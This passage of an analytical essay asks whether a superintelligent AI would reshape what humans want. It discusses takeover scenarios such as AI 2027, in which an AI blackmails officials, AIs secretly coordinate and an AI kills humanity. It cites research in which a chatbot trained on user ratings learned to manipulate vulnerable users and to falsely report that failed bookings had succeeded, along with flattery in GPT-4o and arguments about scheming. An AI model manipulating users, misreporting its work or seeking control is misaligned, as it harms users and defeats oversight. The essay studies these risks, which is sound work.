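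Supreme control also frees the system from competitors, so it can more easily keep preferences about people that take many resources to satisfy. Suppose many AIs compete, and those that keep more resources spread faster. One type leaves 10 percent of its resources to people, and another leaves them nothing. If monitors catch the selfish type half the time and confiscate 15 percent of its resources, it loses 7.5 percent on average. That is less than the generous type gives away, so in Mohseni's model the selfish type takes over. An AI that used a tenth of its resources to keep humans cheerful, or to breed them for their music, would be outcompeted in the same way. With supreme control, it could keep doing so indefinitely.

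### Changing wants to gain power

An AI might also reshape people without caring about them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The five he discusses are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

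Changing human desires isn't on his list, but it could help an AI with everything that is, for as long as people own the computers and can vote to shut them down. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi might need officials to trust it with a bigger data centre, and officials who loved spending time with it would find the request hard to refuse. It might also need workers to build the data centre and everybody else not to interfere, and people with absorbing hobbies are less likely to protest against the construction.

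Mohseni's model treats human wants as fixed, but it can still be used to calculate what an AI would gain by changing workers' tastes. Suppose an AI can produce nothing without human workers, and keeping them at work takes 0.3 of all resources, leaving the AI with 0.7. If it could get them to like cheaper food and smaller homes, so that 0.1 was enough, it would keep 0.9. It would gain 0.2 even if it didn't care what people ate.

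But by this reasoning, reshaping what humans want is only one option among several. Bostrom stresses that convergent reasons let us predict an agent's aims but not its particular actions. The AI could also win cooperation by paying well, lying or doing excellent work. Agent-5 relies mainly on giving better advice than anyone else, and resorts to blackmail only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it.

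### Why these reasons fade

If robots can do all the work, the AI can keep the whole unit of resources by leaving people nothing, whereas even workers with modest tastes would take 0.1. The 0.2 it gained by changing their tastes mattered only while it needed their work. Once robots could replace them, it would have reason to get rid of them, even if it had spent years making them contented.

Something similar has happened in biology. Mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the job that had made it indispensable.

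So an AI has the strongest instrumental reasons to reshape people before it has supreme control, when their resistance is still a danger. But the risk of resistance is also what made changing the woman's love of dinners not worthwhile. Once the AI has supreme control, it can change people safely but no longer needs their trust, labour or acquiescence. Lasting reshaping therefore generally requires a goal that concerns people, such as a satisfaction goal or partial care.

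An AI that wasn't sure its control would last might keep people docile as a precaution. But it wouldn't yet have supreme control, and it might decide that killing them was safer. Changed desires could also last after the reason for changing them was gone. Parents who had learned to love small homes might pass this on to their children, and an AI with no further interest in people would have no reason to change them back. It would have no reason to maintain the taste either, though, and the taste could last only if the AI left people alive. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But even a modest goal might require more than that allows. Bostrom describes an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips, which could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

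A more serious complication is that an instrumental aim can become a final one. *AI 2027* describes how this could happen in training. An AI first learns to impress and flatter people because this helps it do its job. Working out each time that flattery helps takes up computing power, so training gradually removes that step, and the AI ends up flattering people as an end in itself. If a wish for pleased or trusting humans arose this way, it could survive after the AI no longer needed anyone's trust. This seems to me the most plausible way for an instrumental reason to produce lasting reshaping, though it works only by giving the AI a goal that concerns people.

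### Hyper-entertainment

The plot of *AI 2027* shows the difference between temporary and lasting reasons. By late 2029, most people have nothing useful to do and live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows humans would lose a fight with the AIs. Most people choose "hyper-entertainment", which is more exciting than anything people can now imagine, over posting angry messages that change nothing.

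Kokotajlo and colleagues don't give the AI a motive for offering the entertainment, but keeping people occupied helps the AI while factories spread across the land. The entertainment may not change people's desires much, because it could simply be an extreme version of what they already enjoy, like the giant egg that gulls prefer to their own. It lasts only until the AI kills everyone in mid-2030. The AI makes the approving, human-like creatures after that, to satisfy its own drives, when nobody is left to pacify.

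Kokotajlo and colleagues also don't assume that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. They think it might, but they aren't sure it would work on a typical person, so in their story Agent-5 sticks to office politics and lobbying. They add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at this as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. If they are right, an AI could take over without changing what people want at all, so it would have less instrumental reason to reshape those wants, even before the takeover.

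### Could one system get there?

The case for a single winner starts with speed. Bostrom suggests that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage by becoming smarter before anyone else catches up. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of an AI researcher make a year's worth of progress on AI algorithms every week. At that pace, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

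In the story, rival systems make a deal rather than keep the leader in check. The leading American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor that serves a compromise between their interests, and both sides gradually replace their old systems with it. Neither has to trust the other much, because each can watch the replacement happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that nobody could build such a successor today, but that it would be easy once AIs knew how to give a new AI a chosen goal. For the people living under it, such a coalition would be much like a single ruler. It might even make reshaping slightly more likely than extinction, since the compromise would give some weight to human survival even if only one partner wanted humans around.

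The physical world slows all this down. The 300,000 researchers think about 50 times as fast as humans but speed up progress only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Robots must first build the factories that make more robots, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a fully robotic economy would at first take about a year to double in size. In their story, two and a half years pass between the first superintelligence and the takeover. But they think people probably lose their last real chance to regain control at the start of that period, because officials already trust the AI.

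Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this would happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish AI's capability from its power. They predict that people and organisations will hold most of the control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

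Capability is distinct from power, because even a brilliant system can't run an electrical grid unless somebody connects it. Whether people will refuse to connect it is harder to say, and the dispute is largely about how companies and governments behave when they are afraid of losing. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects profit and the race between the United States and China to speed up adoption. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it would be enough if its goals were wrong. Even in *AI 2027*, the AI gains power through human decisions. A committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using a suspicious AI, and later gives its successor more freedom because China is only months behind.

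Suppose several AI agents were told to work separately but worked together to break into a company's computers. This would show that AI agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. But if people then contained them, the incident wouldn't show that a system could hold power against organised opposition.

Nobody has shown that one system would gain supreme control, and Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons why great intelligence alone might not be enough. But that is no reason to think a system with supreme control would leave human desires alone. And even if they are right that AI will take decades to transform society, it may still gain control eventually.

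### Drift with nobody in charge

Human desires could change a great deal without any system having supreme control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI systems mostly do what their owners ask, yet people gradually lose control of the economy, the state and their own culture.

Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because the institutions couldn't run without them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, so the economy largely consists of people making things for one another. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become less responsive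 to them. If AI did most of the work and the policing, every government might be in that position.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have always needed people to carry them. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, which limited how far those ideas could spread. If AI systems write the songs, recommend them and make up part of the audience, a culture could thrive while harming every human in it. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want. Many earlier societies, for example, would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

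Food, leisure and company could all change in this way. AI companions offer unlimited patience, which few human partners can. AI systems could test huge numbers of songs, stories and games and keep the ones people find hardest to put down. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI outbidding people for land and energy, so that ordinary necessities become expensive while virtual worlds and pleasure drugs stay cheap. The woman with the porridge might have inherited her love of coloured lights from grandparents who couldn't afford much else.

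Such a change would push people toward wanting whatever was cheap to supply and held their attention, without any AI having to prefer that result. If the woman's children took up football, markets would probably sell them footballs, whereas a system with a settled preference for quiet humans would steer them back to the lights. Gradual disempowerment therefore makes it more likely that people will come to want different things, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI would change what they want to suit its own preferences.

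Kulveit and colleagues think that companies, governments and cultures, which could in principle keep one another in check, are more likely to make matters worse. A company that replaces its workers with AI can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI. If the state responds to the job losses by giving everyone an income, people depend on the state just when it no longer needs their taxes.

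Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and overlooks that people notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička expects conflict between those who live off AI and those who lose out because of it, and expects outcomes to differ between Europe, China and the United States.

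He is probably right that the change would be neither smooth nor uniform. But he concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that governments with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it grew. People also resist only while they still value what they are losing, as the textile workers valued their trade. A generation that grew up with AI companions might see nothing to defend, so resistance to a change in desires would have to come fairly early.

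Another objection is that people can use politics to keep their power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can tax the gains and redistribute them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that if AI has goals that suit humans, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of computers and robots. Redistribution would then have to give everybody a share of that capital, or a basic income paid for by taxing it.

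Policies like these could do a lot to prevent poverty, and companies would go on making things for human customers. The policies would do less to stop people's desires from drifting. People with plenty of money can still lose interest in being with one another, and if they then spend their money on AI companions, the market will supply more of them.

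## What recommenders and chatbots already do to users

Billions of people use social media, where a recommender, software that picks and orders posts or videos for each user, largely determines what they see. Many also talk to chatbots, which developers train partly on people's ratings of the answers. These systems are far from superintelligent, but they are scored on users' reactions. If such scoring rewards a system for changing what people want, there may already be signs of such changes.

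Evidence that these systems influence people is relevant here only if training rewards the influence and the change lasts after the influence stops. A feed might make a user furious for ten minutes even though its training doesn't reward the anger. A chatbot might get excellent ratings for flattering a user without changing what the user wants.

### Russell's claim about clicks

In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that social media feeds are already reshaping their users. Companies typically design a feed to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what it shows. Russell argues that changing users so that their clicks become more predictable achieves this better than showing them what they like. He also argues that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so such feeds would push users toward the extremes. He lists "the resurgence of fascism"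 among the consequences.

A recommender could get many more clicks from users whose tastes are predictable, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all posts attack the other political party. A moderate clicks on 3 in 10 posts of any kind, while a partisan clicks on 6 in 10 of the attacks and ignores everything else. If the feed picked posts at random, both would click on 3 in 10. If the recommender predicted the partisan's taste and showed her only attacks, she would click on 6 in 10. The moderate would still click on 3 in 10 whatever the feed showed, so turning the moderate into a partisan would double that user's clicks.

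Whether training rewards a recommender for changing its users depends on how far into the future its score extends. If developers train a feed only to predict the next click, it gets no credit for what people come to like later. It will still show attacks to anyone who clicks on them, and some of those people may become partisans, but it would show them the same posts even if it couldn't change them. Reinforcement learning can reward such changes because it adds up rewards over many steps. Carroll and colleagues note that recommenders trained this way in effect follow the real-time rule, which led the system to convert Bob. Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, but outsiders rarely know how far ahead a commercial feed optimizes.

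Even a feed that plans ahead might gain very little by changing people's tastes. Showing people what they already like gets clicks at once, while changing their tastes is slow and unreliable, and the small gain could easily be lost in the noise of millions of clicks. People can also click more on something because they have just discovered it. A woman who finds a channel about steam trains and watches it every evening may have liked steam trains all along. Russell's argument gives good reason to expect that a sufficiently capable system would change its users, but his claim that simple feeds have already done so needs evidence from real users.

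### Taking the ranking away

Most of the good experiments concern politics. Political attitudes are a poor proxy for tastes in food, but a better one for whose company people want. Researchers often measure affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party, as distinct from how much they disagree with them. Someone who comes to dislike those supporters will probably want fewer of them as friends.

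Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that in their Facebook feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues had predicted that polarisation would fall, but they found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

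In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranking but changed what it favoured. Their trial had 23,377 participants and also ran for three months. Friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics supplied 36 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group. The change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. One reason may be that politics makes up only about 7 percent of what a typical American user sees on Facebook.

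Two further trials in the series had similar results. One study of 23,000 Facebook users removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months (described in Princeton SPIA, 2023). *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

Nyhan and colleagues also found something that bears more directly on wants. People in the treatment group saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, but they were more likely to engage with the ones they did see. If seeing less of something had weakened their taste for it, one would expect the opposite. (The posts that still reached them may also have been the better ones.)

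The clearest effect in these trials was on how people spent their leisure time. People with unranked feeds spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but, Iyer reports, more on TikTok and YouTube. They apparently still wanted to scroll or watch something, and went elsewhere when one feed became duller. How much they wanted this kind of entertainment may not have changed, just as appetite may not have changed in the trial of ultra-processed food.

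Frances Haugen, who leaked thousands of internal Facebook documents in 2021, criticised the timing of the test of unranked feeds. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), she argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups, which would have filled an unranked feed with troublesome posts. Meta had also already introduced some of its strongest protections for the election. Another problem is that people with unranked feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

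### Switching the ranking on

The Meta trials mostly removed parts of the feed from people who had used it for years. If a feed changes people early and the change lasts, removing the feed later will have no effect, and researchers could mistake a permanent influence for none.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching between a ranked feed and a chronological one, in either direction. X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between the two in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the study.

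Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 41 percent had a negative view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed. They were also more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. On an index of all these opinions, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered by their scores, to about 55th place. Switching the ranked feed off had no comparable effect.

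Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by what people did while the ranked feed was on. The feed showed them more conservative posts, and some people began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was gone. This lasting change may be more in what people see than in what they like, since the accounts they follow keep supplying the same kind of posts whether or not people have grown fonder of them. Still, people could have unfollowed the activists and mostly didn't, so they presumably had no strong objection to them.

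Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people said they supported. In a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions about current issues may shift more quickly than political identity, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, a trial of this length would miss slow changes in people's deeper attachments. Also, only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who turn down the default may not respond to it like everybody else.

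These results make the trials on Facebook look less reassuring. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so their data were compatible with an effect slightly smaller than the one on X. But their trial and the one on X had only one attitude measure in common, affective polarisation, and it didn't change in either.

The trial on X shows that the ranked feed influenced users and that the influence lasted after the ranking was turned off. It doesn't show that training rewarded the influence. The ranked feed made people use X more, but it could have done so without changing their views, by showing them conservative posts that they already found interesting.

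### Reordering it

Two other groups worked without the platforms' help. They asked participants to install a browser extension that reordered the posts in their feeds before they appeared on screen.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days of normal use, one group of X users spent a week seeing 91 percent fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23 percent more. The 1,256 people who completed the trial rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers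 estimated that shifts of this size equal roughly three years of rising polarisation in the United States. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

People who saw more hostile posts also reported about 5 points more anger on a 100-point scale when asked in their feed, but a survey after the trial found no significant difference. Their feelings about the other party did still differ the day after the trial ended, but Piccardi and colleagues didn't test whether the difference lasted longer.

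A much longer trial had no larger effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking added news from a range of credible outlets, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of that line of 100 people to about 51st place. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy with the other side.

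If a feed's influence simply added up, six months should have moved people much further than a week. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured a stable end point, since people seem to adjust to changes in a platform within about three months. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different rankings. Participants in the longer trial also still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, where the extension didn't work, so changing the feed there too might have had a larger effect. Stray and colleagues ran their last survey while the new rankings were in place, so we can't tell from their trial which effects would have lasted once the rankings were removed.

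These trials also partly test Russell's idea that polarised users are more profitable. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things, whichever way the researchers changed their feeds. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the longer trial, people with the less polarising rankings spent 0.32 minutes more per day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. If hostility were the main reason people stayed on these sites, they should have spent less time on all three.

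However, Stray and colleagues mention an earlier field experiment which found that toxic posts do increase engagement. Neither reordering trial was designed to measure whether people's clicks became easier to predict, which is the core of Russell's claim. Even without Russell's mechanism, a feed can end up full of angry posts if its ranking algorithm learns that people click on them.

### Down the rabbit hole

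Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, found no detectable polarising effect from giving some participants more partisan video recommendations. They built a copy of the YouTube interface, controlled its suggestions, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. YouTube's recommendations nonetheless have a reputation for leading viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones.

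According to the University of Pennsylvania, people watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views. That is roughly one evening's viewing, whereas the "rabbit hole" effect is supposed to take months. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also acknowledges that such experiments can miss small effects. The result therefore makes it unlikely that a short session transforms people, but slow change remains possible.

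Hosseinmardi et al. (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts in place of people. They concluded that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommendations have, if anything, a moderating influence. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos. The homepage recommendations took longer to adjust.

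A bot has no tastes to change, so this method can't show whether viewers become more extreme. It does show how the recommender responds when a viewer's behaviour changes, and the recommendations seem to change to match. If YouTube's training had strongly rewarded keeping people partisan, one would expect the recommender to push partisan videos harder to viewers who had stopped watching them. These findings apply to the period since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and the system may have behaved differently before then.

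### Chatbots that look for easy users

A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone than a recommender does, because it writes its own replies and can fit every sentence to the person reading it. A recommender can only choose among things others have made.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot toward replies the simulated users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

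The researchers trained the chatbot on four kinds of conversation. In the first, the user treated the chatbot as a therapist and wanted approval for something harmful, such as going back to drugs. In the second, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, the user was undecided about something risky, such as trying cigarettes. In the fourth, the user asked about politics. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had gone through, and agreeing with political views, however extreme.

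Most people would reject a therapist who recommended heroin, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to win over in this way. Even when these users were just 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, encouraging their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

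An invented example shows how small the reward for targeting gullible users was. Suppose 2 of 100 users are gullible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sensible advice, while the other 98 do the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice scores 98 − 2 = 96. Encouraging only the two gullible users and giving the rest sensible advice scores 100. Training that optimizes hard enough to gain the last 4 points will produce a model that singles out those two users, and a developer who looks at average behaviour will see almost nothing wrong.

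Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to show the problem, and the remedies Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful replies, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better. But when the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

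When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the reply. Still, the result is a reason not to take a system's expressions of concern as evidence that it cares about people.

This is good evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation. It is much weaker evidence about reshaping, partly because the users were simulated and partly because the chatbot gave none of them a new desire. The user who wanted drugs already wanted them when the conversation began. The chatbot found the users whose existing desires it could most easily please. For a system with millions of users, this may often take less effort than changing anyone. A system that rules everyone and aims to please them all couldn't rely on it, because it would also have to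 deal with the 98 percent.

The conversation about cigarettes comes closer to reshaping what a user wants. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the simulated user more likely to start smoking. The user then enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This is a plausible way to create a new taste, but the researchers had arranged for the user to enjoy the harmful choice, and they call this setup unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

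Carroll and colleagues imagine a slower case, in which a woman called Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than repeatedly reminding them to eat well. So it ignores her request and gradually reassures her, until she eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. The result resembles the paste plan, but the assistant used only friendly conversation.

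There is some evidence from real people that training on human approval can go wrong. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which this kind of training made language models better at convincing human judges that wrong answers were right. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

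The GPT-4o episode shows that the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated also exists in commercial products. But a flattering chatbot mostly adapts its answers to the user, which falls short of reshaping what the user wants or enjoys. Flattery could still have a lasting effect if it reinforced a passing wish that the user would otherwise have dropped. We can't learn much about that from a few days of an overly agreeable ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users for months, ask separately what they want and what they enjoy, and then check which changes remain after taking the chatbot away.

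### Influence without control

People can leave, alter or replace all these systems. Facebook users who found their feed dull went to TikTok. Thousands of volunteers on X let researchers rearrange the posts the company had chosen for them, and X couldn't easily stop it. When ChatGPT became too flattering, OpenAI replaced the model. A recommender that made its users miserable in order to change their tastes would lose many of them before it benefited from the change.

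It is hard to extrapolate from these small effects to a superintelligence. A feed that moves people's feelings by two degrees only reorders posts that others wrote, and it competes with everything else in its users' lives. A system that also controlled their schools, friends and food could presumably do much more. We can't estimate how much more from the experiments, since none of them varied that kind of control.

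Recommenders and chatbots offer some evidence about where a motive for reshaping people might come from. A system can learn to manipulate people without its developers wanting it to. Williams and colleagues found that training a system on people's reactions can teach it to exploit vulnerable people. There is much less evidence that training rewards the recommenders in actual use for changing people rather than catering to them. The best evidence of a lasting change in desires is that some X users kept following accounts they had found through a ranked feed, though even these users didn't change the party they supported.

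## Whether reshaping follows from optimisation as such

One could generalise from the chatbot that learned to exploit gullible users. A superintelligence would search for whatever scores highest by its own measure, and people as they are now would hardly ever score highest. On this argument, we could predict, without knowing what it wanted, that it would change them.

If we could infer reshaping from optimisation alone, nobody would need to argue about satisfaction goals or partial care. Writers on AI risk have made three claims that seem to support this inference but are mostly reasons to expect a bad outcome, which could be human extinction rather than reshaping. The claims are that intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it, that a small error in a goal can ruin the future, and that training gives systems goals that nobody intended.

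### Intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It is partly an answer to the many people who expect a sufficiently intelligent system to work out that altering people against their wishes is wrong, and so not to do it. Bostrom finds support in David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good can't move anybody to act without a desire. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some beliefs do motivate, a system could have other desires strong enough to override them.

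Bostrom also uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. One might call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Intelligence alone would neither stop a system from reshaping people nor make it do so. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have the goal of breeding cheerful humans or of ensuring that nobody ever tampers with human desires. The thesis is about which systems are possible, not which are likely, so on its own it can't be used to predict whether a superintelligence would reshape people.

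Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, one can look at the goal they tried to give it. If it is copied from a human brain, it may inherit the motives of the person copied. Otherwise, one can ask which intermediate aims would help with almost any goal. Only this last method works without knowing about the particular system, and it gives little reason to expect lasting reshaping, because a system with supreme control no longer needs people's trust or labour. The other two methods could predict reshaping, but only if the designers' goal or the copied person's motives favoured it.

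### A future without novelty

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. One of his examples is a mind that lacks only the love of novelty and so repeats its best experience forever. Another is a mind that wants the feelings of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it really does either. He thinks the loss of a single value could make the future almost worthless, and that this is true of more than one value but not of all of them.

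In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would notice that such a future is dull and would not care. Boredom is useful to people because it pushes them to try new things, but a system could get the same benefit by calculating how much trying is worthwhile. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one galaxy on trying every plausible kind. Once further improvements had become negligible, the right plan by its own measure would be to turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever.

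Telling the system how much happier it would be with human feelings wouldn't persuade it to adopt them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering a person a pill that would make her care only about producing tiny titanium cubes. She would be glad afterwards that she had taken it, but that is no reason to take it now. A system that refused to have its own goals changed in this way could still change what people want, because it would be protecting its own goals, not following a general principle that wants should stay as they are.

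A system that values human enjoyment but gives no weight to variety could be led quite directly to reshape people. Suppose a woman's favourite dinner is worth 10 to her if she has it once a month, but only 4 if she has it every day, while a rotation of thirty different dinners is worth 7 a day on average. The system will rotate the dinners if it can't change her, but if it can remove her boredom with repetition, it will serve her favourite every day and score 10. It gains 3 a day by removing the boredom, which it has no reason to keep.

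This example depends on the system having almost the right values. It has to care specifically about the enjoyment of humans who already exist, or it could fill the world with other minds that never get bored. Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on cases like this. In a recent comment quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he says that with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, life and happiness but not about music and freedom. He expects goals that roughly match human values in training but produce completely different outcomes when a powerful system pursues them.

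An AI that kept people happy and loving but did not value their music or freedom would probably reshape what they want and enjoy. So the fragility of human values is a reason to expect reshaping only if training brings the AI's goals close enough to those values for people to survive, but not close enough to protect what people want. If Yudkowsky is right about how far the AI's goals would be from human values, fragility is mostly a reason to expect extinction.

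### Counting possible goals

The inference from "almost all possible goals are bad for people" to "a superintelligence will almost certainly have a bad goal" is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, one should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Getting a probability from such an argument requires a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possibility gets.

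The probability of reshaping depends almost entirely on the measure placed on the possibilities. If each possibility gets equal weight, and the possibilities are that the system reshapes people and that it doesn't, the probability of reshaping is one half. If the equally weighted possibilities are extinction, neglect, reshaping and a system that tampers with its own reward, it is one quarter. If they are one goal for every noun in the dictionary, hardly any of the goals concern people, and the probability is close to zero. These calculations use the same facts about AI and differ only in how they divide up the possibilities.

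Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute an argument of this type from an earlier report by Carlsmith about schemers, systems that behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than sincerely well-behaved systems, because a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a sincere system needs a fairly specific one.

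Belrose and Pope reply that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion. In one experiment, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, and the number of ways to answer them all while matching the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those ways get most of the other problems wrong. Judging by that count, we would expect the network to have learned one of these wrong ways, but it learned to solve problems it had never seen.

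Bad networks are possible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to be nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than guessing on new ones. Ordinary training, however, produced a network that got 98.5 percent of the new examples right. Training evidently favours some outcomes so strongly that we can learn very little about which to expect by counting them. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1 percent.

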